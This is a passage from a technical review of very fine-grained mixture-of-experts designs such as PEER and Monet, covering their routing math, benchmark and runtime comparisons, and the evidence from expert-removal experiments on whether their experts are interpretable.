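$$s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$$

If a token needs experts (1,1) and (2,2), at least one of (1,2) and (2,1) must score as high as the weaker of that pair. A single head with $k = 2$ therefore can't select exactly the two needed experts, except in a tie. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) calls this kind of problem a bias in the retrieval topology, and replaces the sum with a product of row and column scores, combined through a small learned matrix. In PEER, separate heads reduce the problem, since one head can select (1,1) and another (2,2).

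### A network of 128 neurons for each token

Each expert is one neuron of the kind found in any feed-forward layer:

$$e_i(x) = f(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's input and output weights. The layer weights each selected neuron by its router weight $g_i$ and sums over the heads:

$$y = \sum_{\text{heads}} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{selected}} g_i\, f(x \cdot u_i)\, v_i$$

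For each token, PEER assembles a feed-forward layer with 128 hidden neurons from a shared pool, or fewer distinct neurons if two heads pick the same one. The next token gets a different layer, which may reuse some of the same neurons. In a conventional mixture of experts, a neuron works only alongside the other neurons of its expert. "Mixture of A Million Experts" argues that recombining neurons freely makes better use of the parameters.

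Seen as one wide layer, PEER has 1,048,576 neurons, of which at most 128, or about 0.01%, are non-zero for any token. This is as close as a mixture of experts can get to a sparse autoencoder's list of coefficients. One difference is that two learned vectors control each neuron's activation. Its key determines whether the router selects it, and $u_i$ determines how strongly it then responds. Training does not require the two vectors to match the same property of the text.

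### The isoFLOP comparison

*Mixture of A Million Experts* compares PEER with three alternatives at two training budgets, $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. For each budget, models of several sizes were trained, the smaller ones on more text so that every run used the same compute, and the best size was then taken for each method. Each sparse model was an ordinary dense transformer with only the feed-forward layer of the middle block replaced, for example block 6 of 12.

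The mixture-of-experts baseline had 128 experts, each as large as the original feed-forward layer. The product-key memory stored 1,048,576 vectors, and each of its eight heads retrieved 32 of them. The table gives perplexities on C4, the web text used for training, and on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources.

| Middle layer | C4, smaller budget | C4, larger budget | Pile, larger budget |
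|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 | 18.19 |
| 128 large experts | 21.41 | 17.12 | 17.41 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 | 16.34 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 | 14.99 |

PEER also had the lowest perplexity on the three other datasets that He tried, at both budgets. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so on C4 at the larger budget, PEER's loss was 0.107 lower than the dense model's and 0.040 lower than the mixture's. At the smaller budget, the gaps were 0.145 and 0.037. PEER's lead over the dense model shrank as the budget grew, while its lead over the mixture stayed about the same, but two budgets so close together can't establish a trend.

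PEER's baselines don't include a mixture of moderately small experts, such as DeepSeekMoE, so we can't tell whether the benefit comes from one-neuron experts specifically or from using any experts smaller than full size. PEER and product-key memory both read 256 vectors per token, because each of PEER's 128 selected experts has two, but PEER stores twice as many vectors in total. Some of its advantage over product-key memory may come from those extra parameters.

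### More experts, more active experts and more even use

He also varied the number of experts while keeping 128 active. The table gives the perplexity with and without query batch normalisation, which rescales the queries in each training batch so that they spread more evenly over the keys. "Unevenness" measures how far the experts' shares of the total router weight are from equal, and zero means they are all equal.

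| Experts | Perplexity without | Perplexity with | Unevenness without | Unevenness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.47 | 23.47 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 65,536 | 22.61 | 22.55 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 262,144 | 21.54 | 21.47 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.73 | 20.64 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of experts lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.05, with no sign of levelling off at a million. In another ablation, with the total fixed at a million experts, raising the number active from 32 to 512 improved performance, but the gains gradually saturated and the larger settings needed more memory. The best number of heads also rose with the number of active experts.

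The first ablation makes routing sparser and the second runs more neurons per token, but neither changes the size of an expert. He's paper therefore contains no test of whether a million one-neuron experts do better than, say, 65,536 experts of 16 neurons with the same total and active parameters.

With normalisation, the model retrieved all of the million experts at least once on the C4 validation text, compared with 99.8% without it. A single retrieval is enough for an expert to count, so the unevenness figures are more informative. A layer that used about 35% of its experts equally and ignored the rest would have an unevenness of 1.06, and one that used about 22% in the same way would have 1.52.

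These measurements of how often the router uses each expert are the only ones He reports for individual experts. He did not examine which texts activate an expert or whether those texts have anything in common. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things can be used as often as one that responds to a single thing, so PEER's results don't show whether its experts are monosemantic.

### Whether the gain held at larger scale

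In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested PEER independently. They trained models with 134 million to 1.3 billion base parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per active parameter per token, the largest run used about 400 times as much compute as He's larger budget. They matched total parameters more closely than He did, giving PEER 589,824 experts and the product-key memory 1,048,576 vectors. The table shows scores on two tests of factual knowledge for the largest base model.

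| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of 4 experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Product-key memory | 3.4 billion | 9.8 | 39.5 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 |
| Memory+ | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |

PEER still clearly outperformed the dense model. Berges and colleagues judge it about equal to product-key memory overall, although PEER, with 8% to 11% more parameters, scored higher on Natural Questions at all four model sizes and on TriviaQA at three. PEER also beat the mixture-of-experts model on most tests, but that model was a weak baseline because it had only four large experts at this size and used different routing rules in training and testing.

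Memory+, their own improved design, has three memory layers that share one pool of vectors, plus an extra gating step. When they enlarged the pool from 1 million to 64 million vectors, its TriviaQA score rose from 42.9 to 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, a dense model trained with ten times the compute. So enlarging the pool keeps helping well beyond the million items used in PEER, at least for recalling facts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the same enlargement added only two points. Replacing more feed-forward layers with memory layers also helped only up to a point. Three memory layers worked better than one, but six gave the same loss as one.

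In *UltraMemV2*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used PEER's one-neuron experts at a much larger scale. They added a layer of these experts to every block, alongside the ordinary feed-forward layer. They also removed the non-linear function inside each neuron, since selecting the top scores is already non-linear, and replaced product keys with the learned-matrix scoring of *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*.

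Their ablation tests whether one-neuron experts outperform plain vectors at equal parameter count, which He's comparison with product-key memory left open. One version of a model with 430 million active parameters stored 789² plain vectors and retrieved 48 of them. The other stored 558² one-neuron experts, with two vectors each, and retrieved 24. Total parameters, computation and memory access were the same, and the version with experts had a clearly lower training loss and higher benchmark accuracy. Letting each unit's output depend on the input therefore helps even without extra parameters.

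Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of unit size, which He's paper did not. In their design, each unit reads and writes a shortened vector, so a unit can be smaller than a full neuron. They compared vectors of a quarter and an eighth of the token's dimension, adjusting the number of units to keep total parameters and computation the same. The smaller units gave a lower loss. They didn't test even smaller units because a larger pool slows training and inference.

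Their main comparison is with mixtures that use eight experts per token, which they describe as the current standard. They say most earlier memory layers had matched only mixtures that use one. Their model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters averaged 61.8 on a set of benchmarks, against 62.1 for OLMoE, an open mixture that uses 8 of 64 experts. They also compared two in-house models, each with 2.5 billion active and 60 billion total parameters. After 1.6 trillion training tokens, the one with tiny experts scored 60.3 and the mixture scored 61.6. After another 250 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the scores were 69.1 and 68.1.

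A third model had twice the total parameters, 120 billion, but used 256 units per layer for each token instead of 768. It scored 68.3, so doubling the total parameters did not make up for using fewer units per token. In He's ablations, by contrast, enlarging the total pool of experts kept helping, while activating more of them brought diminishing returns. He's models were far smaller and had a single PEER layer, so the relative benefit of the two changes may depend on scale.

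The gain He reported for PEER thus held against dense models and mixtures of a few large experts. PEER has at best roughly tied with a mixture that uses eight smaller experts so far, and that took several changes to PEER. The case for tiny experts therefore depends on speed and memory.

### Why PEER runs slowly

The PEER paper reports FLOPs but no running times, though it warns that an efficient version may need specialised GPU programs, known as kernels. The difficulty is moving the weights. If a token's vector has 1,024 dimensions, a million experts have 2.1 billion weights in a single layer, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the total grows in proportion to the number of experts.

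Moving the expert weights is a bigger problem than storing them. PEER's training batches contained 262,144 tokens. For every token, a simple implementation copies the two vectors of each of 128 experts, or about 137 gigabytes per batch at this width. A dense layer of the same width has 8.4 million weights, which the GPU can load in large blocks and apply to many tokens at a time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same obstacle for very sparse mixtures in general, where reducing FLOPs no longer saves time once each expert receives too few tokens per step.

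Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) measured the effect in *MoRE*. They built a PEER model with 150,544 experts per layer, 448 of them active, and compared it with a standard mixture of experts and with MoRE, their own design. All three have 12 layers and use the same number of FLOPs per token. MoRE has the same total number of parameters as the PEER model, while the standard mixture has about a fifth as many. They trained all three on a billion tokens using four NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

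| Model | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture, 256 experts | 24.26 | 20 minutes |
| MoRE, 1,792 experts | 24.13 | 26 minutes |
| PEER, 150,544 experts | 24.17 | 390 minutes |

A single PEER layer took 5 times as long as a MoRE layer on a batch of 4,096 tokens and 71 times as long on 262,144. Wong and colleagues wrote a special kernel that nearly doubled the speed of PEER's expert step, but PEER remained much slower.

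The perplexities in this test are less informative than the times. A billion tokens is too little training for extra parameters to help much. MoRE's lead over the standard mixture was negligible here, but after 40 billion tokens MoRE reached a perplexity of 12.66 and the standard mixture 14.01. Wong and colleagues also gave PEER queries of only 32 numbers to keep its FLOPs equal to MoRE's, and Huang and colleagues found that short queries make retrieval inaccurate.

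Better software can recover part of the lost time. In He's batches, each expert processes 32 tokens on average (262,144 × 128 ÷ 1,048,576), so the software doesn't need to fetch its weights separately for each token. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMoE*, exploit this by listing every token-expert pair, sorting the list so that requests for neighbouring experts sit together, then loading each group of experts once and processing all its tokens in one matrix multiplication. They report that this cut inference latency from 73 milliseconds for PEER to 6.7 milliseconds for their model.

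In OmniMoE, Shi and colleagues criticise PEER for reducing experts to static vectors without a non-linear step, but that description fits product-key memory better. Their formula for an "atomic expert" is the same as the formula for a PEER expert. OmniMoE's main architectural change is to add an ordinary feed-forward network that runs on every token alongside the tiny experts. Huang and colleagues made a similar choice, so both successors use one-neuron experts to supplement dense computation rather than fully replace it.

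### Designs that stop short of one neuron

MoRE uses experts of a few dozen neurons and reduces the router's computation. It compresses the token's vector to 64 numbers before comparing it with the experts' keys, which are also 64 numbers long. The router still scores every expert, but each score takes much less computation, and the keys are not tied together in a grid. In one comparison at equal FLOPs, the standard mixture had 128 experts of 32 neurons and MoRE had 1,536 experts of 24. MoRE reached a perplexity of 11.96, compared with 14.01 for the standard mixture, and processed a prompt in the same time, but it had five times as many parameters to store.

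*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) uses an ordinary router to pick a few experts, then keeps only the neurons within them that have the largest gate values. It selects individual neurons by their own activations rather than by routing to them, so it doesn't need a huge router.

DeepSeek has moved in another direction with Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram is a large table of vectors, like a product-key memory, but it has no learned router. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens of text into an address in the table, so the system can identify the entries it needs before the model starts computing and fetch them in advance from cheaper memory. With total parameters and FLOPs held constant, the loss was lowest when 20% to 25% of the parameters that a token leaves unused went to Engram and the rest went to ordinary experts.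 In a model of about 10 billion parameters, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

Engram's triggers are also known, unlike PEER's. A short sequence of tokens triggers each Engram entry, although unrelated sequences can share an address by accident.

The large open-weight models do not use single-neuron experts as PEER does. Of the nine that Wong and colleagues list, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has the smallest experts, with 512 neurons each.

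## How does Monet build 262,144 experts per layer, and what does it cost?

PEER has to store every expert. At a token width of 2,048, a million one-neuron experts take up 4.3 billion weights per layer, or about 103 billion in a 24-layer model. Monet avoids this by building its experts from reusable halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Monet* to get enough experts for each to have a single meaning.

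### Composing an expert from two halves

The numbers below are for the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet, which has 24 layers, a token width $d$ of 2,048 and 16 neurons per expert. Monet comes in two versions, which cut the experts in different places. Horizontal decomposition cuts between the expert's two weight matrices. First half $i$ holds the input weights $U_i$ and computes the 16 activations. Second half $j$ holds the output weights $V_j$ and turns those activations into an output vector. Expert $(i,j)$ is therefore

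$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned constants and $\sigma$ is a squared ReLU.

With $n$ halves of each kind, a layer has $n^2$ experts but stores only $2n$ halves. Doubling the number of halves doubles the weights and quadruples the experts, so the weights grow with the square root of the number of experts. The table gives the weights in one layer at a width of 2,048, excluding the router and the constants.

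| Layer | Experts | Neurons per expert | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional dense layer | none | (8,192 in total) | 34 million |
| PEER | 1,048,576 | 1 | 4.3 billion |
| Separately stored experts of Monet's size | 262,144 | 16 | 17.2 billion |
| Monet | 262,144 | 16 | 34 million |

Monet's layer is the same size as the dense one because 512 halves with 16 neurons each make 8,192 neurons, the conventional $4d$. The layers in the 850-million and 4.1-billion-parameter versions also match the dense size. So Monet can combine feed-forward weights in many more ways than a dense model without adding any.

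Monet's router works like PEER's, with eight heads and two lists of 512 sub-keys, except that each head uses all $k^2$ pairs of the best $k$ first halves and the best $k$ second halves, instead of only the top $k$ pairs. For each head $h$, the router turns the scores in each list into weights that add up to one, $p_{hi}$ for the first halves and $q_{hj}$ for the second, with a weight of zero for halves outside the best $k$. Expert $(i,j)$ then gets the weight $p_{hi}\,q_{hj}$. Monet avoids sorting the scores by estimating the cut-off for the best $k$ from their statistics over a batch.

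### The reordered sum

Written out directly, the layer adds up every expert in every head:

$$y = \sum_h \sum_i \sum_j p_{hi}\, q_{hj} \left( V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j \right)$$

Computing it this way would mean visiting 262,144 pairs for each head. But $V_j$ doesn't depend on $i$ or $h$, so it can move outside those two sums, and $q_{hj}$ can move outside the sum over $i$. In the term with $c_j$, the weights $p_{hi}$ add up to one and drop out. This leaves

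$$y = \sum_j V_j \left( \sum_h q_{hj} \left( \sum_i p_{hi}\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) \right) \right) + \sum_j c_j \sum_h q_{hj}$$

The layer computes this from the inside outwards:

1. It computes the 16 activations of all 512 first halves, whether or not the router selected them.
2. Each head averages these activations with its weights $p_{hi}$, which leaves one list of 16 numbers per head.
3. For each second half, the layer adds up the eight lists with the weights $q_{hj}$.
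4. It multiplies each result by $V_j$, again for all 512 second halves, and adds everything up.

Steps 1 and 4 are the two matrix multiplications of an ordinary feed-forward layer, where each neuron's activation is always multiplied by the same output weights. Between the two multiplications, Monet adds a mixing step where the router determines which output weights the activations reach. All the activations pass through this step as eight lists of 16 numbers, or 128 numbers, which is a tight bottleneck for a layer with 8,192 neurons.

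### The vertical version

Vertical decomposition puts some of the neurons and some of the output in each half. The left half $i$ has 8 of the expert's 16 neurons and produces the first 1,024 numbers of the output. The right half $j$ has the other 8 neurons and produces the remaining 1,024. Each half reads the activations of both. With $a_i = \sigma(U^1_i x + b^1_i)$ for the left neurons and $a'_j = \sigma(U^2_j x + b^2_j)$ for the right ones, the expert is

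$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V^{11}_i a_i + V^{12}_i a'_j + c_i \\ V^{21}_j a_i + V^{22}_j a'_j + c'_j \end{bmatrix}$$

The same reordering works here. The terms $V^{12}_i a'_j$ and $V^{21}_j a_i$ combine weights from one half with activations from the other, so they go through the mixing step as before. The terms $V^{11}_i a_i$ and $V^{22}_j a'_j$ each involve only one half. The other half's routing weights sum to one, so the layer multiplies each half's contribution by its own routing weight, summed over the heads.

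The vertical version has the same number of weights and does better on benchmarks. Park and colleagues don't explain why, but the terms that involve only one half avoid the 128-number bottleneck, which may help.

### Monet's sparsity doesn't save computation

A token uses very few of Monet's experts. In the example that accompanies the code in dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), between 11 and 102 of the 262,144 experts have a weight above 0.01 for each token in the phrase "City and County of San Francisco". Such sparse routing would save nearly all of the layer's computation in an ordinary mixture, but it saves none in Monet because the layer computes every expert half before multiplying most of them by zero.

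The appendices of the Monet paper confirm this with a count of FLOPs for a forward pass over about two million tokens.

| Model | Parameters | TeraFLOPs | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.345 billion | 6,226 | 0.518 |
| Monet, one router per four layers | 1.465 billion | 6,745 | 0.510 |
| Monet, one router per layer | 1.767 billion | 8,018 | 0.511 |

The standard Monet uses 8% more computation than the dense model, and a Monet with a router in every layer uses 29% more. The difference between the two Monets implies that each router has about 17 million parameters, half as many as the feed-forward layer it controls. Because the routers are this large, Park and colleagues compute the routing weights once and reuse them for four layers, which lowered the score by only 0.001.

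The large saving described in the paper's abstract, where parameters grow with the square root of the number of experts, is thus relative to storing 262,144 separate experts. Monet saves neither memory nor computation compared with a dense model. Its total and active parameter counts are the same, apart from the few parameters that any model looks up by token.

Software that skipped the unused halves could in principle avoid much of the work, but every token needs different halves. Mixture-of-experts models usually handle this by placing experts on separate devices and sending tokens to them. Park and colleagues consider that impractical with 262,144 composed experts, so they chose to compute every half for every token.

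### The uniformity and ambiguity losses

Monet's training objective adds two terms to the usual prediction loss. The uniformity loss spreads the routing over all the halves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2Hn} \sum_h \left( \sum_i \log p_{hi} + \sum_j \log q_{hj} \right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $n$ is 512. The logarithm of a weight near zero is a large negative number, so halves that receive little weight raise the loss. The loss reaches its minimum, $\ln 512 \approx 6.24$, when all the halves have equal weight.

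The ambiguity loss pushes each head to concentrate on one half from each list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H} \sum_h \left( (1 - \max_i p_{hi}) + (1 - \max_j q_{hj}) \right)$$

It is zero when one half takes all the weight.

On a single token, these two goals contradict each other. They are compatible if the uniformity loss applies to weights averaged over many tokens, so that each token uses few halves but different tokens use different ones. The formula doesn't show this averaging, but the measured values require it. Park and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model with several strengths $\lambda$ for the two losses:

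| $\lambda$ | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

At Monet's chosen setting of 0.001, the leading half-expert in each list takes about 50% of the weight on average. At 0.005, it takes 74%. Pushing the router towards a single choice reduces capability very little, at least in this range. The ablation doesn't measure readability, so we can't tell from it whether a lower ambiguity loss makes the experts easier to interpret.

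The uniformity loss also fits poorly with the goal of one concept per expert. Some concepts are far more common in text than others, so if every half gets equal use, common concepts have to spread over many experts and rare ones may have to share. The loss also acts on the two lists separately. If first half 1 joined only second half 1, first half 2 only second half 2, and so on, the loss could still be at its minimum with only 512 of the 262,144 experts in use.

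### Capability at 100 billion training tokens

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and trained dense models with the Llama architecture on the same data. The dense models have slightly fewer parameters because they lack routers. The scores are average accuracies on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
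|---|---|---|
| Dense, 770 million | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| Monet vertical, 850 million | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Monet horizontal, 850 million | 0.446 | 0.466 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 0.484 | 0.518 |
| Monet vertical, 1.4 billion | 0.478 | 0.510 |
| Monet horizontal, 1.4 billion | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Dense, 3.8 billion | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| Monet vertical, 4.1 billion | 0.511 | 0.550 |
| Monet horizontal, 4.1 billion | 0.503 | 0.535 |

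The dense model has the highest average in all six comparisons. The vertical Monet trails it by about one percentage point in most of them, and the horizontal Monet by two to three. These gaps are small enough that Park and colleagues fairly call the performance competitive. But Monet also uses more computation, so it falls slightly short of the weak claim, which requires a readable model to predict as well as a dense one for the same compute.

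Monet scored lower than OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion total parameters and 1.3 billion active ones. OLMoE had a zero-shot average of 0.502 after 100 billion training tokens, while the vertical Monet with about the same number of active parameters scored 0.478. The two models trained on different data, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the performance Monet loses by using experts to organise a dense layer rather than enlarge it.

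Park and colleagues also compare Monet with sparse autoencoders. They replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google, with reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma models. The zero-shot average fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with autoencoders for the feed-forward outputs, and to 0.337 with autoencoders for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. In the second case, the model was close to guessing on several tests.

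A model loses performance when it runs on its autoencoders' reconstructions. Monet avoids this loss because its experts perform the model's own computation. The comparison is less relevant to a researcher who only wants to read the features, because an autoencoder can analyse a copy of the activations while the model runs on the originals with no loss in performance.

### Example experts

The first evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic comes from lists of the tokens for which the router gives an expert the most weight. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one expert's list consists of names of U.S. states, such as Iowa, Virginia and Nevada, and another's of parts of chemical formulas. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a different one to "Bay" in "Bayesian". In a version trained on code, an expert responds to strings in several programming languages. Park and colleagues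 also fine-tuned a model on images and found experts that respond to a colour or a background in both pictures and text.

Other lists are less coherent. The "Bay Area" expert also responds to "Water" in the names of water authorities in San Diego, Portland and South Florida. An expert labelled "Biology" responds to "tortoiseshell" and to species threatened with extinction, but also to "tortilla", "tortured souls" and "couture". These words are similar mostly in spelling. An expert for "idiot" also responds to "idolatrous".

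The lists show only the strongest responses, but weaker ones may make up most of a polysemantic unit's activity. The examples are also a selection, and Park and colleagues don't estimate how many experts are this clear.

Park and colleagues tried to automate the labelling by having Monet generate descriptions of its own experts. They averaged the embeddings of the tokens that activate an expert and put the average in place of X in the prompt "What is the meaning of the word X?" For an expert that responds to "cartilage", the answers included a thin, protective membrane and a tough, elastic substance that forms the outer layer of cells. These answers are related to cartilage but wrong. Because the method describes the average token, it would also give a plausible answer for an expert whose tokens have little in common. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they show this method only through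 examples and that it still needs a quantitative evaluation.

### Removing experts by subject

The stronger evidence comes from removing experts and measuring which abilities the model loses. In the first experiment, Park and colleagues grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into 14 domains. They assigned an expert to a domain if the expert's routing weight was at least twice as high in that domain as in any other. They then removed all of one domain's experts and tested the model on all 14 domains.

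Because four layers share each set of routing weights, the 24-layer model has six groups of 262,144 experts, or about 1.57 million in total. About 32% of these met the criterion for some domain. History had the most, with 118,407, and the catch-all "Other" had the fewest, with 11,045.

They applied similar procedures to three other models, and the table averages the results over the 14 domains, in percentage points of accuracy.

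| Model | Loss in the targeted domain | Loss in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Monet's removals were the most selective. In chemistry, for example, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing among four answers, while the other domains lost 0.3 points on average.

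The result for Gemma is misleading, however, because the losses in the table are relative to Gemma without autoencoders. An appendix also gives the scores with autoencoders but before any features were suppressed. Inserting the autoencoders lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and suppressing a domain's features then lowered it by only another 0.3 points in that domain. So suppressing the features removed almost nothing, although the comparison suggests it removed too much.

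The procedure removed an average of 6% of the dense baseline's neurons per domain, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, so some of the extra damage to the dense model may come from the larger cut. In OLMoE, the other baseline, no expert met the twofold criterion because each handled all the domains about equally, so Park and colleagues instead removed the experts that were most often the strongest for a domain. The lack of specialised experts in OLMoE is evidence that ordinary mixtures of its size don't sort knowledge by subject, at least by this criterion.

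The model also kept much of its knowledge in each domain. Accuracy in biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, so the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy in law, which had 47,179 experts, fell by 0.8 points. Some domains also have few questions. Engineering has 145, so its loss of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

### Removing programming languages and toxicity

The results for programming languages are clearer. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Monet on code, assigned experts to languages as they had to subjects, and tested the model on MultiPL-E, a set of programming problems in many languages. The score is pass@100, the percentage of problems where at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

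| Language removed | Experts removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |

Removing fewer than 4% of the experts took the model from solving nearly a third of the Python problems to solving almost none, while scores in the other languages fell by about one point. The number of experts doesn't predict the effect, since JavaScript had by far the most experts and its score fell the least.

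After the Python experts were removed, the model continued one Python function with a shell script that starts a web server, and another with a C-style main function. It may still be able to solve the problems but no longer keep to Python while writing the answer. Programming languages are also easier to separate than subjects like economics and business, because they have distinctive keywords and punctuation. The experiment included no other model, so we can't tell how much of the selectivity is due to Monet.

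For toxicity, Park and colleagues used a different rule. They ran the model on toxic prompts, computed the correlation between each expert's routing weight and a toxicity score, and removed the experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. They then had the model continue 1,200 difficult prompts 25 times each. The table gives the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation and the average zero-shot score on the eight benchmarks.

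| Experts removed | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.478 |
| 1.0% | 90.9% | 0.479 |
| 4.1% | 76.8% | 0.478 |
| 14.4% | 56.4% | 0.467 |

Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced toxicity without lowering benchmark scores, though most toxic prompts still produced a toxic continuation. The example toxic experts have correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.35, so toxicity is spread over many weakly related experts. Park and colleagues don't compare these results with removing the same number of random experts. That comparison would show how much of the drop in toxicity at 14.4% removal comes from general damage to the model.

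All three experiments select experts using simple routing statistics, a method Park and colleagues call "basic and minimal". They also remove thousands of experts at a time. An expert that responds to five unrelated things in Python code would count as a Python expert, and removing it would have the same effect as removing five monosemantic experts. The results therefore show that Monet separates broad domains, but not that each expert has one meaning.

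### Why one expert is hard to isolate

Monet's experts share parameters, so they are not independent. In the horizontal version, all 512 experts that use first half $i$ have the same 16 neurons and respond to the same inputs, and all 512 that use second half $j$ write the same vectors. Each expert therefore shares a half with 1,022 others.

When Park and colleagues remove expert $(i,j)$, they set the weight of that pair to zero. They delete no stored weights, and other experts still use both halves. The paper nevertheless describes the method as directly resecting knowledge from the model.

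The reordered sum also no longer works if even one pair is removed, because it requires every expert's weight to be the product of a number for $i$ and a number for $j$. The straightforward alternative is to expand the two short lists into 262,144 weights for every head and token, which takes much more memory and computation.

Park and colleagues tested only removal, but steering, which means strengthening a unit to change the model's output, has the same problem. Raising $p_{hi}$ strengthens expert $(i,j)$ along with every other expert that uses first half $i$ in that head, and raising $q_{hj}$ does the same for experts that share second half $j$. Steering would be easier if each head selected only one half from each list, because a researcher could then swap the selected expert for another without affecting any others in that head.

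The sharing also complicates the claim that Monet escapes superposition. A horizontal layer has 8,192 neurons, as many as a dense layer. If its 262,144 experts stood for different concepts, each first half would have to help represent about 512 of them. The neurons would be as polysemantic as before, and the pairing of halves would identify the concept.

### Later designs with independent experts

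Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a model of about 80 million parameters whose experts share no weights. Each of its eight layers has 1,024 one-neuron experts. Because each expert outputs a single vector, they could list the words that vector makes more likely. For one expert, these were "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

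Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. But blocking an expert for numbers or one for discourse words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them.

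Ternovtsii and Bilak went through the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clearly monosemantic and 65% moderately polysemantic. Most of the rest handled very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another. This count doesn't support their description of the experts as monosemantic by construction, which rests on each expert reading one direction and writing one direction. The model is tiny, and the judgements are about an expert's output, not about what activates it. Still, Monet lacks such a count, and this one suggests that hand-picked examples can make the average expert seem far more monosemantic than it is.

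*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates the experts' outputs. Each layer has 768 experts, and each expert reads the whole token vector but writes only one of its 768 numbers. The vertical Monet partly does this too, since its left and right halves write different parts of the output. After training on 10 billion tokens, the wide-expert model's loss was 2.417, which is better than the 2.452 of a dense model with about the same computation per token but worse than the 2.22 of a standard mixture of experts with slightly more.

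To measure readability, Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe each output number from passages where it was large, then checked the description on new passages and corrected for descriptions vague enough to fit other outputs. Their design scored 0.523, the dense model 0.375 and the standard mixture 0.268. The standard mixture therefore had the lowest loss but was the least readable by this measure. This is limited evidence against the strong claim, because the experts in a standard mixture all write to the same outputs, and their sum can be hard to interpret even if each expert is easy to interpret. Mankash and colleagues cite Monet but didn't test it.

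Training may also be harder with so many experts. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), enlarging the expert space in designs such as Monet makes routing more sensitive and training vulnerable to imbalance and unused experts.

*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small project that builds on PEER and Monet. Each expert has its own weights, and the router first picks a pool of experts and then experts within it. Pools specialised in code, biomedical text and academic citations without supervision. According to the post, monosemanticity of the individual experts is still a goal, and every training run so far has used a model with under a billion parameters and taken less than 24 hours.

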